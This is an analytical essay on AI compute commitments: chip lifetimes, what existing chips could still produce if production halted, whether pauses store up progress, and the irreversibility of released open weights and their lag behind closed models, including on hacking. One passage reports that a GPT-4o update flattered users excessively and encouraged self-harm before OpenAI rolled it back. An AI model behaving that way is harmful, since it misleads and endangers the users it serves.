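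In 2026, the supply of chips was tight enough to favour keeping old ones. Rental prices rose by about 30% early in the year, and Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which had opened in 2024. A glut of new chips would favour retiring old ones, because rental prices could fall below the cost of running the oldest.

Chips are also used for different work as they age. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Someone who bought a chip a year after its release got a year less of that use. But Epoch AI notes that chips remain in wide use after they drop out of frontier training. A three-year life may be fair when estimating compute for training the strongest models, but too short when the estimate also includes answering users'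 questions.

Davis and Socolow could test their 40-year assumption on thousands of generators that had already closed, but almost all AI chips are too new to show how long they last. Two thirds of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 was less than a year old. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, but this hardly affects it, because chips from before 2024 made up only about 8%. How long the 2025 chips last won't be clear until about 2028 at the earliest, and by then a much larger number will have been added.

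### The commitment ratio for chips

The commitment ratio compares the change in remaining commitments with the year's actual output. In 2025 the stock rose from about 6.7 million to 20 million H100e, an addition of 13.3 million. With a five-year life, those chips bring 67 million H100e-years of new commitments. The average of the stock at the start and end of the year is also about 13.3 million, so the chips delivered roughly 13 million H100e-years during the year. With no late or early retirements:

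R = (67 − 13) / 13 ≈ 4

With a three-year life, new commitments are 40 million H100e-years and R is about 2. The table gives the results for other lifetimes. Its estimates of remaining commitments use Epoch AI's quarterly figures to split the 20 million H100e by year of sale, and assume that each year's chips went into use in the middle of the year on average.

| Assumed chip life | New commitments in 2025 (million H100e-years) | Remaining commitments at end of 2025 (million H100e-years) | Commitment ratio |
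|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 27 | 23 | 1 |
| 3 years | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| 4 years | 53 | 62 | 3 |
| 5 years | 67 | 82 | 4 |
| 6 years | 80 | 102 | 5 |

The ratio is one less than the lifetime in years only because the stock tripled during the year, which made the year's additions equal to the average stock. With growth of 2.6 times in 2026, the ratio is about 3.4 for a five-year life and about 1.7 for a three-year life.

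These figures count chips sold and assume they run all the time. Neither simplification changes the ratio R much. Counting only the chips in use would lower both new commitments and output, as long as the number in use also roughly tripled, and idle time cancels out in the same way. Breakdowns cancel only in part. If an average of 80% of the new chips are working over the five years and nobody replaces the others, R falls from 4 to about 3.

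The world's power plants had a ratio of 0.8 around 2011. AI chips exceed that even with a life of only two years, a twentieth of a power plant's, because the industry is growing so fast. In a typical year around 2011, power plants added 21 Gt of new commitments. Spread over 40 years, these added about half a gigatonne to annual emissions of 12 Gt, an increase of 4%. In 2025, owners of AI chips added as much capacity as they had on average during the year.

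### Today's chips as a share of tomorrow's

A high commitment ratio suggests that past decisions have already determined much of the future, but the growth that produces this high ratio for chips also shrinks the share of the future stock that today's chips will make up. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year, today's chips will make up 1/g of it after one year and 1/g³ after three, assuming none are retired. The ranges below assume growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year.

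| Years from now | Today's chips as a share of the stock | Today's chips as a share of all compute delivered since today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33–40% | 55–61% |
| 2 | 11–16% | 27–35% |
| 3 | 4–6% | 13–19% |

By contrast, at the rate of power plant construction around 2011, and again ignoring retirements, the plants existing at the start would still account for about 88% of annual emissions three years later. A climate policy that exempted existing plants would therefore leave most emissions unaffected for a long time, whereas a rule that applied only to new AI chips would cover more than nine tenths of the stock within three years if growth continued.

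The right-hand column is the relevant one for someone worried about the total amount of AI use. Today's chips will do more than half of all AI computing in the coming year. They will do up to a fifth of the total over three years, even though they will be a small part of the stock by the end of that period. How much the first year matters depends on what people can do with that compute, which we can't tell from the number of chips.

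Growth may not continue at this pace. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends would increase annual purchases of compute about 2.2-fold each year. But spending on AI chips and datacenters is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after 2026. If companies kept buying as much compute each year as in 2026, about 32 million H100e, the chips sold by the end of 2026 would still make up 35% of the total three years later. Any estimate of existing chips' share of future compute therefore depends largely on a forecast of later purchases, which commitment accounting deliberately leaves out.

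### Sites under construction

The datacenters that Epoch AI tracks take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Most of the chips that come online in 2027 will therefore go into buildings that already exist or are under construction now.

Data Centre Magazine reports 25.3 GW of datacenters under construction in the Americas, but this includes datacenters of all kinds, and there is no equivalent count for AI sites alone. If half of this capacity is for AI, which is a guess, it would hold 14 million H100e at the density of today's largest sites, or 19 million if the new chips are 40% more efficient. Over five years, that would add 70 to 97 million H100e-years, without allowing for idle time, breakdowns or delays.

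We can also check the growth forecast against this pipeline. If the running stock is 31 to 42 million H100e at the end of 2026, growth of 2.5 times means adding 47 to 63 million in 2027. Even if all 25.3 GW were for AI and opened that year with the more efficient chips, the pipeline would add only about 39 million. The rest would have to come from other regions, new chips in existing buildings, or unusually large gains in efficiency. Efficiency gains that large do happen, as the projection for Google's Omaha site shows. Without them, growth will slow and today's chips will keep a larger share of the total.

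Sightline Climate and SemiAnalysis disagree about how many sites will open on time. Some projects, such as those of QTS and Oracle, have clearly run late. But Epoch AI finds that the compute at the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which would be impossible if large projects were generally stalled.

Delays affect the estimate less than the argument might suggest. If the stock of computing capacity grows 2.5 times in a year, today's chips make up 40% of it at the end of that year. If a fifth of the new capacity arrives a year late, the stock grows 2.2 times and today's chips make up 45%. If half is late, they make up 57%. A late site still counts toward the total unless it is cancelled. Its chips start their five-year life later, and if the power supply is fixed, the owner can fill the building with a newer generation that does more work per watt.

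Projects that exist only as plans may well be cancelled. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, counted 509 GW of announced or planned datacenters in the United States and assumed that companies will complete about 183 GW (36%) by 2032, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*. For comparison, the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks total 20.4 GW, including cooling and other overhead. Funding can also lag well behind announcements. Broadcom and two investment firms plan to enable more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, but CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* mentions one completed round of funding, $35 billion for a 1 GW project already underway. How firmly such agreements bind the companies depends on the contract terms.

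A half-finished datacenter is a weaker commitment than a half-finished coal plant. In the Brookings analysis, a typical 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing and networking equipment. Developers can order most of that equipment late in construction, so one who stops before then avoids about two thirds of the cost. Once the campus is open, the owner has good reason to install new chips when the first ones are retired, because the building and grid connection are already paid for and can outlast several generations of chips. A five-year estimate counts only the first set of chips and so leaves out any replacements.

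## What existing chips could still produce if no more were made

A coal plant that runs normally produces about as much electricity in its last year as in its first. The number of operations an AI chip performs each year also stays about the same, but each operation can achieve more as developers find better ways to train and run models. The H100e-years counted so far therefore measure how much work the chips will do, but are a poor guide to what that work will achieve. Under the "no new chips" cut-off, what existing chips could still produce depends mainly on how fast methods can improve without growth in computing capacity.

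### How task length depends on compute

Forecasters use a quantity called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a new method lets developers train an equally capable model with half the operations, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra used effective compute in an early forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and several later models use it too.

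*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, links effective compute to the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. For software tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The first equation in their model makes the time horizon Y depend only on effective compute:

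Y = F(A × C)

C is the compute used for training, and A is the multiplier from better methods. The second equation, which comes from the economics of innovation, describes how A grows:

yearly increase in A = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas, and k is a constant. A positive λ means more experiments bring more progress, and a positive β means ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

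Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of methods, k × E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which requires:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The last step needs the shape of F. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates for years, and in this model that is possible only if F is a power law, in which Y is proportional to (A × C)^γ for some fixed γ. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then:

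growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The growth rate of the time horizon is a constant multiple of the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. Whitfill and his co-authors applied this relationship to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those forecasts, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the old trend.

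Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods for models of very different sizes, so A is roughly fixed and only C varies. If the power law holds, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95% after a correction for the larger models having too little training text for their size. However, the lines flattened somewhat at the top, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. It also tests only the first equation, while an estimate for a fixed stock of chips depends on the second.

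### Five years on a fixed stock

Applied directly, the final formula implies that the time horizon stops growing as soon as compute does. But it describes a steady state, and methods would go on improving for years after the cut-off, because researchers could still run as many experiments each year as before. With E constant, the second equation gives:

A after t years = A at the cut-off × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

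Here g is the growth rate of methods on the cut-off date. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods multiply effective compute by about 3.5 a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 3.5, or 1.25. They also find that OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. With better methods included, effective compute grew about 11.5-fold a year while time horizons grew 3.3-fold, so the time horizon rose roughly with the square root of effective compute.

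The table applies these figures to three assumed values of β. Its last column shows how long the same gain in time horizon would take at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

| Assumption | Gain from methods after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Gain in time horizon after 5 years | Equivalent time on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips, β = 0.5 | 2.6× | 8× | 17× | 4.1× | 14 months |
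| No new chips, β = 1 | 2.3× | 5× | 7× | 2.7× | 10 months |
| No new chips, β = 2 | 1.9× | 3× | 4× | 1.9× | 7 months |
| Compute keeps growing | 3.5× | 43× | 525× | 380× | 60 months |

On these assumptions, five years without new chips would bring 7 to 14 months' worth of progress. A β of about 1 or more fits the paper's remark that the growth rate of methods adjusts within months when compute growth changes. If 9% of chips failed each year and none were replaced, the middle case would drop from 10 months to about 7.

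The table assumes that each developer keeps its present share of the chips, which is unlikely. OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15–20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, so they could grow for a while by renting chips from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and its *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising just as fast. At that pace, if no more chips were made, the two companies would be using all the existing ones in little more than a year.

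If a developer had five times as much compute for training and experiments from the first day, the middle case would give a 13-fold gain in time horizon over five years (with λ also equal to 1), or a little over two years of progress on the old trend. This is close to an upper limit, since it would require social media companies to give up the chips that rank their posts and advertisements. Developers can also devote a larger share of their own chips to training. Epoch AI has suggested that this could keep training runs growing at the same rate for a year or two after growth in total compute slows. Developers can make this shift only once, and it leaves fewer chips for experiments and customers.

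### When the halt begins

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more detailed model that also includes researchers' labor and AI's growing contribution to it. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

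In 2026 one of the model's developers simulated a halt to all growth in training and experimental compute. The run used an unreleased version of the model and the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters. Without the halt, those assumptions led to an Automated Coder in 2030.

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
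| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Halting compute growth at the start of 2027 would make the wait for an Automated Coder about four times as long. The developer explained this with a rough calculation. Experimental compute was growing about threefold a year and the human research workforce about twofold, and compute accounted for some 70% of the resulting growth in research effort. Without new compute, research effort would grow at only 30% of its normal rate. Progress in methods would slow gradually toward that level, averaging about half its normal speed over the first 12 years. Training compute, which contributes roughly half of all progress, would stop growing at once. With only the other half continuing, at about half speed, overall progress would run at about a quarter of its normal rate.

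Waiting two years makes the halt much less effective, because it only stops new chips from being added to the existing stock. By 2029 that stock would have grown rapidly for two more years, and the Automated Coder would be only about 1.2 years away without a halt. The halt extends that to 2.2 years. It delays the later step to superintelligence more, lengthening it by about a factor of three.

The predicted dates are less reliable than the pattern. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, notes in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing one of the model's 33 parameters could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each further doubling of the time horizon gets easier. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026)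 conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They switched to measuring how much AI speeds up programmers.

The default dates have also moved. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. That milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder. If they are right, a halt at the start of 2027 would come months rather than years before it, and the run that begins in 2029 is the better guide to the halt's effect.

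### Gains that come only with scale

The figure of 3.5 for yearly progress in methods comes from a period when compute was also growing fast, and that growth may have caused part of the progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. After adding other improvements from published work, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

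Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target and 1/29 to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017, they estimate that it needed about 1/77. A better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training text also saves more at large scale. Those two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

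If chip production halted, the Transformer would keep its advantage at today's scale, and a new design of equal merit would still bring a large gain on existing chips, so the halt would not end 88% of progress. It would stop only the automatic increase in each method's advantage as training runs grow. If that increase makes up half of the measured yearly progress, which is a guess, methods in the middle case of the table would improve 1.6-fold instead of 2.3-fold in the first year, and the five-year result would drop from 10 months to 7. The experiments are also limited, since their largest Transformer had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than leading models, and they cover only the first stage of training.

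*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that compute limits alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. The results of Gundlach and colleagues are compatible with this, because a method can take little compute to discover and still help mainly in large models. Researchers with a fixed but very large stock of chips could then keep finding improvements and use them at the scale they already have.

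Small operators would be worse off. Gundlach and colleagues found that better methods gave a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale over 11 years, or at most 1.5-fold a year. Some people expect that better methods will eventually let a single machine do the training that now takes a datacenter. Going from 100,000 chips to eight would require a 12,500-fold gain, which would take seven and a half years at 3.5-fold a year but more than 22 years at the small-scale rate.

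### AI as a source of research labor

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without additional chips. This is the possibility that matters most for a fixed stock of chips. Their main model rules it out by assuming that experimental compute is the only input to better methods, and they say their forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

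The best evidence that it might comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They had put the chance of that level below 4% even in their most aggressive August forecast.

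These estimates warrant caution. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

Tadepalli (2026) disputes that figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that as AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and that this compute caused part of the acceleration. Counting it reduces AI's share to less than half. The dispute matters here because a ban on new chips would stop the growth of experimental compute but leave AI's help with research in place.

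Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If compute is fixed, doubling that speed takes 3.5 times as much research labor. METR (2026) had already guessed in July that researchers would need to work 3.5 times as fast to double overall research output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic's researchers must be about ten times as fast as they would be without AI. Her number is higher partly because, if training compute keeps growing at its old pace, progress in methods must more than double for total progress to double, and partly because ideas get harder to find sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up.

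With a fixed stock of chips, a one-time increase in research labor would not sustain progress for long. Under Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much labor makes software progress 3.5 times as fast at first. But in the middle case of the table (β = 1), five years would bring only 16 months' worth of progress instead of 10 months' worth, because researchers exhaust the easier ideas sooner. To keep methods improving at the old rate, labor would have to grow fast enough each year to make up for the missing growth in compute. If experimental compute had been growing threefold a year and labor twofold, labor would now have to grow about fivefold a year.

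Hiring people can't increase research labor fast enough to accelerate progress on a fixed stock of chips, but AI might, since better methods produce better AI researchers. With the same inputs, progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency (A) multiplies research labor by more than about 2.4. If a doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, each one would also have to do about 20% more useful work. That margin is small enough that an error in any of the inputs could change the forecast from slowing to accelerating progress, and none of them is known to within 20%.

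Two constraints make a runaway less likely than this calculation suggests. AIs doing research need chips to run on, which leaves fewer chips for experiments. More research labor may also become nearly useless without more experiments. The AI Futures Model assumes that research effort can rise at most 15-fold without more experimental compute, however much coding labor AI supplies. Greenblatt's formula has no such limit. Data from a period when labor and compute both grew quickly can't settle which version is closer to the truth.

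An estimate of what existing chips could produce should therefore cover two cases. In one, AI's help with research speeds up progress for a time, and five years on a fixed stock of chips bring roughly one or two years' worth of progress. In the other, each improvement helps produce the next, and for as long as that lasts, the number of chips on the cut-off date sets no useful limit on capability. Averaging the two would hide the important disagreement over which case is right.

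### More work from the same chips

Training sets what a model can do, but the installed stock of chips also determines how many copies of it can work at once. The usual unit of computing capacity, 8-bit operations, is misleading here because it leaves out a chip's memory and its links to other chips, both of which often limit how fast AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) can work. Using an index that also accounts for these limits, Epoch AI found that worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

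An estimate for a fixed stock can't extend that trend, because the extra growth comes from newer and better-balanced chips joining the stock and would end if no more were made. But the comparison does show that a count in H100e understates how much agent work recent chips can do. The two growth rates differ by a factor of nearly 1.8 in a single year.

Better software could still raise the output of existing chips. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains little of this, since chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year. The rest comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones, more efficient ways of running models, and perhaps thinner profit margins.

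Even a much slower improvement would greatly increase output. In the earlier example, a site with 100,000 H100e used half its compute over five years to produce 18 trillion answers, assuming a fixed amount of computation per answer. If the computation needed for an answer of the same quality fell by two thirds each year, the site's output would triple each year, reaching 81 times its first-year level in the fifth. The five-year total would be 24 times as high, or more than 400 trillion answers. Retiring the chips a year early would prevent about two thirds of that output, whereas retiring a coal plant a year early would prevent only about a fifth of its emissions over a five-year period.

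Users may not want 24 times as many answers of the same quality. They tend to move to stronger models, which often use more computation per answer, so part of the gain goes into quality instead of quantity. The improvement would also slow under the cut-off, for the same reasons that progress in training would. Owners can also apply many of these savings to published models without the original developer's help.

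### Whether a pause stores up progress

A hardware overhang exists when the available chips could train or run much more capable AI than anyone has yet built. People who oppose pauses in AI development often argue that a pause creates one, because chips and ideas accumulate during the pause and developers make up the lost ground in one large step when it ends. Whether this happens depends on what the pause stops. The table compares four ways of spending two years, using the square-root relationship from above. It assumes that chips grow 2.6-fold a year where production continues, and that β is 1.

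| What happens for two years | Time horizon within reach at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 11× |
| No large training runs; chips and research on methods continue | 9× |
| No training or research; chips continue | 2.6× |
| No new chips; training and research continue | 1.9× |

A ban that covered only large training runs would let developers recover most of the lost progress with their first big run after it ended. It would still delay stronger models by up to two years, which is valuable if others use the time to prepare. But it would also replace a series of smaller steps with one big one, giving everyone less experience with the models in between.

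A ban on new chips would hold back much less progress that could be released suddenly when it ended. Developers would use each improvement in methods as they found it, so their products would already include the gain of 1.9 by then. Progress would then return gradually to its old rate. In the model, it would exceed that rate only if the supply of chips grew faster than it did before the ban.

Computing capacity might catch up quickly after a ban ended if manufacturers had kept improving their designs and building factories in the meantime. Without that preparation, catching up would be slow. Epoch AI estimates that it takes one to two years to build an ordinary large datacenter, about two to upgrade a chip factory substantially, and four to five to build a new leading-edge factory. A ban that let factories keep making and stockpiling chips would defeat its purpose, because owners could install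 several years' output within months.

The case for a large overhang after a training ban also depends on companies continuing to buy chips at the old rate. They buy chips to earn money from better products. Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to raise spending in steps, checking the returns before each one, and under a training ban there would be no new models whose returns they could check. Purchases could then fall well below 2.6-fold growth. But demand for running existing models might be strong enough to sustain purchases, as the tight rental market of 2026 suggests.

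Research on methods could also fall short. The 9-fold figure assumes that it continues at full speed during a training ban, but developers couldn't test the methods that show their value only in large models. If methods improved half as fast as usual on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon within reach would be about 5 times the starting level instead of 9. A training run several times larger than any before it may also fail at first for ordinary engineering reasons.

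## Released model weights and what they make permanent

A ban on new chips or on training would not withdraw the models that developers have already published. Publishing weights is the closest thing in AI to an irreversible act, because copies cost almost nothing to make and the developer cannot recall them. How much risk this locks in is harder to estimate, since it depends on what people can do with the models and how soon something better replaces them.

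### What a developer can take back

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs as a hosted service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. It could ask Hugging Face to remove the model, which would make it harder to find, but existing copies would still work and their holders could share them.

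Copying even a very large model takes little effort. The 200-gigabyte file from the earlier example downloads in 27 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Stored at half a byte per weight, they would fill 1.4 terabytes and take about three hours to download at the same speed.

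A developer that has not released a model can still delete it, offer it to a few customers or publish its weights later, provided nobody steals them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls release "one-directional" because a developer cannot take back weights it has published. Waiting therefore has value, since the developer may learn something in the meantime that changes its decision. A simple comparison of today's risks and benefits leaves this value out.

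In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected organizations that defend software. It could have ended that access. But in September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that a downloadable Chinese model also had strong hacking abilities. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with the developers of open models. A developer that withholds a model keeps control of its weights but can't stop others from building something similar.

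### The benefits of a file that nobody can withdraw

Many users want open weights because the developer can't take them back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this among the advantages of open weights, along with the ability to adapt a model to a particular task and to run it without sending data to its developer. A company that builds a product on a hosted model has to adjust whenever the provider changes or retires that model.

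The risk management framework groups the benefits of open weights under outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader distribution of power. Researchers who study a model's internal workings usually need its weights. The framework also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. One of the framework's two authors is Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the GLM series of open-weight models, so it has an interest in the question.

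Some of the benefits go to people commercial developers have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long advocated open software.

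Open models can also help defenders. Moonshot argues that such models let more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old, neglected systems, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models while fending off an attack on its systems.

An estimate of committed harm leaves out the benefits of released weights, just as an estimate of committed emissions leaves out the value of the electricity a coal plant will generate. Anyone deciding whether to release a model has to weigh both the harms and the benefits.

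Many products already depend on these models. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, though OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from companies such as OpenAI. When a provider fixes a flaw in a hosted model, every customer gets the fix, but each company that has built on an open model has to install the new version itself. According to the framework, there is no guarantee that these companies will do so.

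### How far the public level trails

Because nobody can withdraw published model weights, the capability of the best open-weight model can only stay the same or rise. Researchers usually express that capability as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a given level and an open-weight model matching it.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a general index to when the weights of an open model that scored no higher became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on November 4, 2026. Its score of 337 matched that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model on that date scored 368.

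A lag measured this way falls suddenly when a strong open model appears, then grows by one day each day until the next one. The lag is therefore lowest on release day, and release-day figures understate the average. If a new leading open model came out every 90 days and each was 60 days behind at release, the average lag would be 105 days. Raschka's release-day figures show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

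Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient because an open model with a slightly lower score can still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. It thinks both figures may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers couldn't prepare for, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

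Mozilla bases its estimate of 4.4 months on METR's measurements of time horizons. The time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months in its data, so a lag can be converted into a ratio of task lengths:

ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time) = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The best closed model can thus handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one. Mozilla also finds that the time horizon of open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. This extrapolation is doubtful because open developers learn a lot from closed models and would have to make more of the advances themselves once they caught up.

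### Why the lag differs for hacking

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks on small networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In AISI's earlier internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months.

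In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to measure the lag of GLM-5.3. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the older GLM-5.2, released in June, and found its overall capability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025 and its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
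|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index, daily average | 4 months, or 6 with the stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
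| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general capability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. They used different tests and models, so it is not safe to conclude that the hacking lag is always longer.

The lag between open and closed models also depends on how hard the tasks are. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on one set of hacking tests, 32% against 24%, but fully solved none of 41 especially hard tasks involving the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models solved 20 on average. A lag can only be calculated once open models reach the same level, and at that time they had not. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain K3's weakness in this area. That would make sense if closed models seldom answer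 such requests, because there would be few answers to train on.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a fixed set of tests can't show the long-run trend. In their account, a leading company makes an advance, such as models that reason step by step, and pulls ahead until others work out how to copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras based on such advances, and find that in each era open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. This is compatible with Raschka's flat figures, because open developers may be copying each advance faster while closed developers produce the next one sooner.

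With a lag of three to seven months, today's closed capabilities would become public between March and July 2027, counting from early December 2026. This forecast depends on future training and decisions to publish, so in an estimate of commitments it is more like a list of planned power plants than a count of existing ones. Under the "no new releases" cut-off, the public would keep what it already had on that date, plus any improvements people could make to it.

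The same method gives a rough estimate of how much one release adds. Without K3.1 Pro, the best open model on December 3 would have been at least as good as Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the closed frontier. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, so its release advanced the public level by at most 84 days. Although the release is permanent, it raises the public level only until others publish an equally good model.

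### What limits the use of published models

Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. At half a byte per weight, holding Kimi K3's weights in memory would take at least 18 H100s. At around $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $450,000. The risk management framework therefore predicts that well-resourced groups will account for most misuse of the largest models.

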